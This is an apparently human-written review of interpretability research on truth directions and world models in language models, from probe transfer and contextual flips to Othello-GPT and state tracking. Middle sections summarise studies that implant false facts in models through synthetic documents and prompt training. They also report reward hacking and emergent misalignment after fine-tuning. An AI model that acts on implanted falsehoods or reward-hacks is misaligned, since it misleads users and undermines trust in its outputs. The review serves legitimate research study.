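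The measure is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test statements. A probe whose readings closely match those of another probe that works on these statements will also work on them, so the excellent fit is less surprising than it first appears. The measure is still useful because the ordinary angle between two directions can mislead. Most of the 8,192 dimensions hardly vary in these data, and differences in those dimensions make two probes look unrelated even when they give the same answers.

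Post-training seems to make sycophantic answers harder for truth probes to detect. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74, which is well short of reliable detection. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The Qwen models showed a similar drop only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly, so the effect depends partly on how the probe is built.

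### Statements that need several steps

Looking up where Paris is takes one step. Poulis and colleagues made their statements harder by adding steps. Statements in one series give the number of listed cities that are in a given country. Those in another give the result of one, two or three arithmetic operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52 or (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13.

For single facts, and for pairs of facts joined by "and", probes worked almost perfectly from the early or middle layers. For arithmetic, probes needed later layers and did well only with a single operation. A probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 when tested on three. Counting had a similar limit. Probes did well on lists of two cities, which a model can compare directly without counting. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, while one trained on two-city lists fell to 0.57.

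Asking the model to judge a statement, by putting "Is the following correct?" in front of it, made the truth direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the direction found without the question. Instructions of this kind also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic had been weak on simple facts, but with these instructions they reached an average of 0.96. Without such an instruction, a model may never compute whether a statement is true, because predicting the next token often doesn't require it.

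Poulis and colleagues present the decline with difficulty as a limit of truth directions, but they did not check whether the models could solve the harder problems. If a model cannot work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) in one forward pass, it has no answer to compare with 13, so it would show no truth signal even if its truth direction were perfect. The longer lists are clearer evidence of a limit, because a probe trained on them found usable information about truth, but in a different direction from the one for short lists. However, the statements also got longer as they got harder, and the four models studied had at most 9 billion weights.

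Vicidomini's results similarly suggest that the signal depends on what the model knows. A single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.938 on 45 pairs of statements about very familiar facts, but 0.792 on more obscure facts, of which the model could complete only 32 percent. A probe that could use all dimensions also did worse on the obscure facts, falling from 0.989 to 0.854.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

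Most truth probes have only two outputs, so they must classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a mistake because a model may have no information either way. Someone with a map can see that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no reason to mark the statement false. A probe trained on labels from the map may learn to reproduce them without detecting what the model has stored.

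Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented entities to create statements that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They made similar statements about medicines and word meanings and tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion weights. Ordinary two-way probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even when the probes could abstain. The researchers then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" that used every token of the statement instead of only the last. This combination classified the statements much better and transferred better between subjects.

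The directions for "true" and "false" were nearly unrelated. They scored 1.93 on a measure of how many independent directions a pair spans, where exact opposites score 1 and unrelated directions score 2. This score is easy to overinterpret, because the "true" probe has to separate true statements from invented ones as well as from false ones, which pulls its direction away from the line between true and false. The result does show that invented statements lie off that line, rather than at a midpoint that would represent "unsure".

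If a model can mark a statement as outside its knowledge, describing it as an indifferent bullshitter is incomplete. But a network could recognise the invented name "Staakess" as an unfamiliar string of letters without evaluating whether the claim about it is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names may not represent the ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge. A better test would use real but obscure places whose names look as normal as those of famous ones.

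### Judging a statement and answering a question

In Marks and Tegmark's editing experiment, the model had to say whether a statement was true. Later experiments tested whether the same kind of direction affects how a model answers questions, and found much smaller effects. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-8B's activations along various truth directions as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer by about 5 percent. The general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07. The edits mostly strengthened answers the model was already confident in and did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

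Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad edited the activation just before the word that completes a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in". They compared how the edit changed the log-probability of the correct word and of a random one. The two changes differed by 0.44 standard deviations when the edit used their own direction for "true", but by only 0.16 when it used the difference of averages, which had worked best for Marks and Tegmark. A direction that strongly affects whether a model judges a statement true may therefore have little to do with how the model recalls the fact.

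People often hope that a model's activations contain more information about truth than its answers do. If so, choosing answers by the truth direction should be more accurate than letting the model choose. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) derived a direction from the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers, then chose the candidate answer furthest along it. In five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, this beat ranking the candidates by their log-probability, by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a correct answer can have a low log-probability just for being long or oddly worded. A fairer comparison would be with the answer the model gives when asked to choose.

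The gain was largest, at 38 to 52 points, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. One possible explanation is that models represent popular myths as false even while repeating them, which would be striking because a signal for what is frequent in the training data should not do that. Another is that correct answers in the set share a style, such as denying that something happens, and a direction fitted to examples from the set could pick up that style. A direction fitted to ordinary factual questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, which makes a general signal against myths less likely.

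Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found a neat way to remove cues in the answers. They had three small models answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to detect whether the added word fitted:

| Model's answer | Added word | Does the word fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Yes |
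| Correct | False | No |
| Wrong | True | No |
| Wrong | False | Yes |

When all four cases are equally common, the length or style of an answer cannot help a probe, because each answer is equally likely to be paired with a fitting or an unfitting word. Probes trained this way on one set of questions had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which covers more obscure subjects. They beat conventional probes in five of these six tests, although the conventional probes had done better on the original questions in two of the three models. We would expect this pattern if conventional probes rely partly on cues specific to their training set.

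Small neural networks usually did better at this task than linear probes. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal, but the design of the task could also explain the gap. Deciding whether the added word fits requires combining two facts: whether the answer is correct and which word follows it. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined them, while a small network can combine them itself. The networks could therefore do better even if the model represents the answer's truth along a single direction.

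## Does the truth signal persist across contexts?

In most experiments on truth directions, the model processes one short statement with little or no text before it. A conversation can run to thousands of tokens, and much of that text may be the model's own arguments for something false. If models have no lasting record of what is true, the signal should follow the surrounding text. Researchers can check this by training a probe on isolated questions and applying it late in a conversation.

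### Opposite day, consciousness and chakras

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a probe on the activations at the answer token to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. "Yes" was the factual answer to half of the questions, so the word itself was no help. A margin score measures how well the probe separates the two answers:

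margin = sum over questions of [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

Here φ is the probe's reading before conversion into a probability. If the factual answer gets 3 and the other gets −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the probe now ranks non-factual answers above factual ones.

A warm-up experiment showed that such a probe can easily mislead. Before the test questions, the researchers inserted a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The exchange includes two sample answers, one of which places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Adding it turned the margin negative. The probe may have learned to detect which answer the model ought to give, which is normally also the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on questions from both settings, so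 that it had to find a direction that separates fact from falsehood in both. It found one, which shows that Gemma's activations still carried information about which answers were factual on opposite day, even though the model was answering only 11.8 percent of general questions correctly.

The researchers then applied the retrained probe to two longer conversations. One, which an earlier paper had published, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither of them. The researchers replayed the scripts as though Gemma had produced the model's side. On general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. On questions tied to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in much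 the same way:

| Percentage of correct answers | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

Whether a model is conscious is contested, so the label "correct" in the third row is debatable. The chakras conversation is the clearer case.

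The flip also occurred when Gemma itself held the consciousness conversation, and it appeared in every layer where the probe worked. It was somewhat weaker in the version with 12 billion weights and nearly absent in the one with 4 billion. Qwen3-14B showed the same flip on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation, so the researchers could not test it further. The main finding therefore rests on one family of models and a few conversations.

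The effect of an activation edit can also change with context. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that pushed Gemma towards "yes" when nothing preceded the question. The same edit pushed it towards "no" after the chakras conversation, but towards "yes" again after the consciousness conversation.

### A changed belief or a changed role

One reading is that the conversation changed what the model believes. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as any change in a model's statements or actions after text has accumulated. Gemma's beliefs shifted by that definition, but so would an actor's beliefs at the start of a performance. Lampinen and colleagues favour another reading, in which the direction tracks what the model's current role would assert.

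Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung as Gemma took each side in turn. A change in belief might explain one swing, but is unlikely to explain a new one with every message. The margin barely moved when the earlier text was a science-fiction story, requested by the user, about a civilisation inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma, but still much less than in the conversations. So a topic has little effect unless the model appears to have spoken for one side.

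The opposite-day control does not count against the role reading. Someone playing that game says false things without sincerely asserting them, so a direction for "what this character sincerely holds" would pass the control and still flip when the character becomes a mystic. Gemma may still represent the truth about chakras in another direction. One could look for it by adding several such conversations to the probe's training set and testing on a new one, as the researchers did with opposite day.

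Playing a role does not seem to be enough to flip the truth signal. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested 15 historical characters, mostly on Llama-3.3-70B, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They compared falsehoods the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, with falsehoods on the same topics the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made the model identify itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but it raised the score of the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43. Truths the character would have known scored 0.86. When a user objected that many experts disagree, the fine-tuned models stood by the accepted falsehoods only 14 percent of the time, often retracting them while staying in character.

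The role had some effect, since falsehoods the character accepted consistently scored above those it rejected, but the signal did not reverse. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues tested the model's own answers in the Gemma experiments. This difference probably doesn't explain much, because the results for the historical characters were similar when the statements appeared in the model's turn. A more likely explanation is that the Gemma scripts had the model argue for the same claims that the questions then tested. The evidence fits role-playing better than a change of belief, with the refinement that taking on a character has little effect on the signal, while a record of having argued for a claim can reverse it.

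*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes could still predict a model's answers when the model was instructed to deceive, and that some internal features flipped. The probes predicted the model's output, whether true or false, so their success does not show what happened to any separate record of the truth.

### How premises shift the signal

Beliefs should respond to new evidence, so some sensitivity to context counts in the signal's favour. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether the signal responds to the right things by giving models with 7 or 13 billion weights a hypothesis preceded by premises. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, and the hypothesis is about when New York has its shortest days.

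One probe on Llama-2-7B was trained on hypotheses without premises. It assigned hypotheses an average probability of being true of 0.50 when they appeared alone. When the premises were included, the average rose to 0.78 for hypotheses that followed from them and fell to 0.24 for hypotheses that contradicted them. When the premises were marked as incorrect in the prompt, these averages moved back to 0.59 and 0.41. A direction found in isolated sentences therefore also reflects whether a sentence follows from the text just before it.

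Unfortunately, it registers irrelevant text as well. Schouten and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

error = |p(hypothesis after irrelevant text) − p(hypothesis alone)| / |p(hypothesis after its premises) − p(hypothesis alone)|

The error should be 0, but for the same probe it was 0.90 with unrelated premises and 1.04 with strings of random characters, so irrelevant text moved the reading about as far as relevant text did. This is partly because the probe's training set contained no premises. A probe of the same type trained with premises had errors of 0.58 and 0.52, which is better but still poor.

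When a prompt calls a true premise incorrect, a model could rely on the prompt or on its own information. Schouten and colleagues compared a base model, OLMo-7B, with its post-trained version. In the later layers of the post-trained model, the readings depended more on what the prompt asserted. The researchers suggest that post-training makes a model more likely to treat earlier statements as true, even when its own evaluation contradicts them. This could help explain why a replayed script affects a chat model so strongly.

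They also tested whether the model uses the direction when it makes the inference. In Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations at the end of each premise towards "false" and applied the probe at the hypothesis. The probe's probability that the hypothesis was true fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premises, and rose for those that contradicted them. If the edit had merely carried over to later tokens, both should have changed in the same way. The model therefore seems to use a premise's position along the direction to evaluate what comes next. The effect is modest, and the researchers measured it with the probe, not with the model's answers.

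### Training false facts into the weights

Any record of truth that outlasts a conversation must be in the model's weights, and one way to study it is to change it through training. Sturgeon and colleagues found that some kinds of training move the truth signal much further than role-play does. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on bad medical advice, which tends to make models behave badly in unrelated areas too, an effect called emergent misalignment. After this training, the signal for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from false to true, and the model defended 56 percent of a wider set of false claims when challenged.

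Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts of four kinds in Llama-3.3-70B. For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it is true, with supporting background and consequences. A language model then turned the description into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, averaging 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, much as in pretraining.

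They then measured how deeply the model held each implanted fact, such as the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test resistance to challenge, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a passage, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model represented implanted facts the same way as known truths.

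The model used most of the implanted facts in all three kinds of indirect task and defended them in debate. Asking a different model, Qwen3-32B, to reason for longer made little difference. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. The least plausible facts were the least robust. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

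An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for false facts that appeared only in a persuasive prompt, which models often abandoned when challenged. This is further evidence that such probes partly reflect the current context. Slocum and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and looked for any direction that separated the implanted false facts from true facts, both implanted and not. They tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on.

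| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No probe could tell these facts from truths |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Three of five passed as truths |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Probes detected them |
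| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Probes detected them |

If a probe detects a claim, that does not prove the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe could be picking up a trace of that difference.

The probability that the original model gave to the false version predicted fairly well how firmly it would take hold (r² near 0.6 on most measures). Paraphrases of one description were enough for direct questions, but the model used the fact widely only when there were many kinds of document. Documents that cited respected institutions worked about as well as documents that cited nobody. On this evidence, the weights come to mark a claim as true when varied texts state it consistently and it does not conflict too strongly with what the model has already learned. A sceptic could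 fairly call this a lasting record of what texts agree on.

A false belief can also pass these behavioural tests and still fail to guide what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means scoring well through a trick, such as ending a program before its tests can run. The model then endorsed this view even in debates. If it had fully absorbed the view, learning to hack should not have made it misbehave elsewhere. But after reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed such tricks, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A short instruction that hacking was fine in this case, given during reinforcement learning, did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

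Documents were better at creating a new association, between reward hacking and certain ethical views, than at overriding an old one. The implanted belief was a judgement about what is acceptable, so the failure may not extend to plain facts such as a baking temperature.

### False facts supplied in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues found that persuasive prompts gave models only shallow beliefs, but one could train a model to take its prompt more seriously. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, mainly with Qwen3-8B. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag, and then put new false facts in the tag. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in its answer or its written reasoning. On simple questions,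 the rate of belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

These beliefs held up less well than facts that the researchers trained into separate models one at a time. In one test, the user objected twice, the second time citing authoritative references. The original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6 percent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 percent. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source, raised the trained model's rate to 55 percent. Individually trained facts survived more often than in either version of the trained model, and they also held up better on questions that assumed the true version.

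The internal evidence is harder to interpret. Sutradhar and Roger translated activations into likely words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. Just after a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words and the trained model 0.013, about the same as for a true fact. The trained model seems to have stopped marking the claim as false. However, training also reduced the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may have become less critical of its prompt in general. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, came to act on the fact often, but it usually cited the prompt as its source.

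Training a model on a single false fact can also weaken its general ability to recognise fiction. The researchers asked models whether various things were real, including an invented mineral called orrenite. The original model gave such inventions an average probability of 0.008 of being real. After training on one false fact, the average rose to 0.343, while confidence in real things hardly changed.

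### Which kinds of persistence are established

The weights support a stable distinction between true and false for ordinary facts. This distinction persisted through long, strange conversations in Gemma and fluent role-play in Llama. It also remained in the "opposite day" test, even though the model's answers contradicted it. Training can add new claims that the model then marks as true, applies widely and maintains when challenged, at least if the claims are plausible. Models therefore have a lasting record of truth in the sense that what they mark as true depends on more than the current text.

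The objection is much stronger for questions about the conversation's own topic. No one has found a direction that keeps its meaning in every context, and in the Gemma results a well-controlled direction reversed on exactly these questions. The signal also doesn't reliably return once the pressure stops. Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin on chakras moved substantially back towards the facts but did not become positive, and the margin on general facts unexpectedly shrank.

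## Do models track the state of a described world?

Unlike the location of New Orleans, the location of a key can change during a story. Once a character moves the key from a drawer to a pocket, a model that tracks the state of the story should treat "the key is in the drawer" as false. This is hard to test in ordinary text, because researchers would need to know the full situation at every token. Most experiments therefore use small worlds with exact rules, such as board games and street maps, where a program can compute the true state after each step.

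### A board that never appears in the training data

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change many squares, so the last few moves are not enough to work out the position.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of the squares where the players had placed discs, with no board, colours or rules. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorised games do not explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with a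 particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

The team then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time. Small neural networks used as probes had error rates as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained Othello-GPT. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A direction for "mine" stands for black on odd moves and white on even ones, so no single direction stands for black throughout a game. Linear probes trained to predict "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white were right up to 99.6 percent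 of the time.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations at the latest move until the probe gave a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, the average after editing was even lower, at 0.06, so the network was not just recalling similar games. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a multiple of the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

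The network does not rely on the board representation alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods at once. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that shallow versions of the network do not use the board representation. The basic finding also holds in larger models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

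### Robot programs and a control for the probe

If the activations store only a list of moves, a flexible probe might learn to work out the position from the list itself. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Each training text showed five pairs of grids, before and after, followed by a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. The texts never showed the grids in between. After training on 500,000 of these texts, a model with 350 million weights wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new tasks. (The model had no built-in means of interpreting the examples, which Bender and Koller thought a learner would need.)

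Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. For the control, they kept the activations but changed what the commands meant, so that "turn left" might turn the robot right. They recomputed the robot's path and trained new probes to read it. If the activations only stored the list of commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the real ones.

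| Average accuracy (percent) | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer neural network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes always did best with the real meanings, which suggests that the model had already worked out part of the robot's state. The last column exaggerates the difference, because four of the five commands turn the robot under the reassigned meanings, compared with two under the real ones, and this makes its direction harder to predict anyway. Exchanging left and right is a fairer test. The gap there is small, as we should expect, because the new path mirrors the real one unless an obstacle gets in the way, so a probe could convert one into the other fairly easily. The study did not edit activations, so it shows that probes can read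 the robot's state from the model but not that the model uses it.

### Valid directions from an impossible map

A model can make good predictions without keeping a record of the situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is legal if the column still has room. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

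A better test looks more than one move ahead. Let L(q) be the set of all legal continuations from a state q. According to a classic result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two states are different exactly when some continuation is legal from one but not from the other:

q₁ ≠ q₂ if and only if L(q₁) ≠ L(q₂)

Suppose two positions differ only in one column, which holds 990 discs in the first and 980 in the second. Every continuation of up to ten moves is legal in both, so it takes at least eleven moves to tell them apart. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, given two different states, it finds the continuations that are legal in one but not the other.

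The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, with start and end points taken from real taxi rides. Each training text gave the start point, the end point and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal ones.

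| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score, recall (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes when 75% of turns are detours | 0% | 74% |

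The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. A probe could usually recover the current location from the model, but the turns the model allowed from that location depended on the route taken to reach it. The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the routes from the random-walk model. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors in otherwise correct routes would not explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

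These models could predict well with a faulty map because ordinary trips rarely exposed the faults. The first model was trained on shortest routes, which never include recovering from a wrong turn, so little in its training data required it to learn that different routes can lead to the same corner. Similarly, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both tests, while a version trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed as soon as the researchers replaced some of its moves. The championship version also trained on far fewer games, about 112,000 compared with 20 million, so the style of play may not be the only reason for the difference.

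If next-token prediction gives too little weight to differences that matter later, training a model to predict several future tokens at once should help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this on street-like networks. The average similarity between activations for routes with the same goal and the same next intersection rose from 0.22 with ordinary training to 0.32 with four-token prediction, but four-token prediction also encouraged illegal shortcuts. Adding a penalty for differences between the model's forecasts of its later activations and the actual ones raised the similarity to 0.38. The researchers report that the penalty also reduced the shortcuts and made routes through Manhattan more robust.

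### Planetary orbits

A year after the taxi study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network draws on the right world model when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, which follows Newton's law:

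F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented these quantities should have needed few examples. But when the researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time.

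Vafa and colleagues also trained Othello networks to output the board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the real board. They concluded that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. The networks may retain more than that. In the same study, a transformer first trained on Othello moves learned to judge whether there were more black or white discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one trained from scratch.

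Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the way the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, neighbouring positions were therefore as unrelated as distant ones, and the network never fully learned which were close together. Without accurate positions it could not work out distances, and so could not work out the force either. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the network more stable. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it could use:

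| Past positions available | Fit for the shape of the orbit (R²) | Fit for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network represented the ellipse that the planet follows, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. With two, it represented Newton's force. The second result is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately:

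next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

The network receives every quantity in the formula directly except the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network limited to two positions therefore almost has to compute the force. The version with 100 positions made better predictions, so good prediction did not favour Newton's account over Kepler's. An ellipse correctly describes an orbit but doesn't directly give the force. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not repeat the test of learning a new task.

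### Why depth limits tracking

Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to update the board after each move of a full game, as a person following along would. Anything a transformer works out in one layer can reach later positions only through higher layers, so each update would need another layer. Nanda and colleagues note that the longest games, at 60 moves, would therefore take 60 layers.

Repeated swaps show the problem in its simplest form. Suppose five objects start in the order A B C D E:

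| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

A network that worked through the table row by row would need another layer for each row. But it can also combine swaps before it knows the order of the objects. The first two swaps together move the object in position 1 to position 3, and the objects in positions 2 and 3 each move one place forward. The last two together exchange positions 1 and 5, and positions 3 and 4. One layer can work out both combinations in parallel, and the next can merge them into a single rearrangement. Each layer doubles the number of swaps covered:

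swaps covered after n layers = 2ⁿ

A hundred swaps then need only seven layers, since 2⁷ = 128. The number of layers still grows with the number of swaps, though, and a trained transformer has a fixed number. With three objects, a different method works at a fixed depth for any number of swaps. With five or more, a widely used but unproved assumption in complexity theory implies that no such method exists, so any transformer must fail on some long sequences if it has to answer in one forward pass. (It can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, which the section on written reasoning discusses.)

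Li, Guo and Andreas (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, 2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements and looked for signs of each method. They found no evidence of step-by-step updating. In some models, the length of sequence for which a probe could read the final order roughly doubled with each layer, as expected if they were using the grouping method. Other models first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used grouping for the rest. Models sometimes learned different methods when only the order of their training examples differed.

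With either method, the lower layers represent how a stretch of the sequence rearranges the objects, not where each object currently is. A probe for the objects' current positions could therefore miss much of the computation that tracks them.

Accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then dropped steeply, usually sooner in the models that relied on odd and even. The depth limit is unlikely to be the reason, because the main models had 12 layers, enough in principle for 2¹² = 4,096 swaps. The models had learned methods that did not work far beyond the training lengths. The study leaves open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

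### Models trained on ordinary text

Vafa and colleagues (2024) also tested general-purpose language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But it scored only 0.21 on the compression test, because when two sets of clues left open the same seating plans, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. These models are now old, and the puzzles tested only the models' answers.

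*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) is a more current test that distinguishes four kinds of update. In a computer program, for example, a variable x may keep its value, take a new one (x = 2), change by some amount (x = x + 5), or swap values with y. Moving the key in the story is the second kind, replacement. Only the key's last location matters, and attention can retrieve it directly, however often the key has moved. Much everyday text may require no harder kind of tracking than this.

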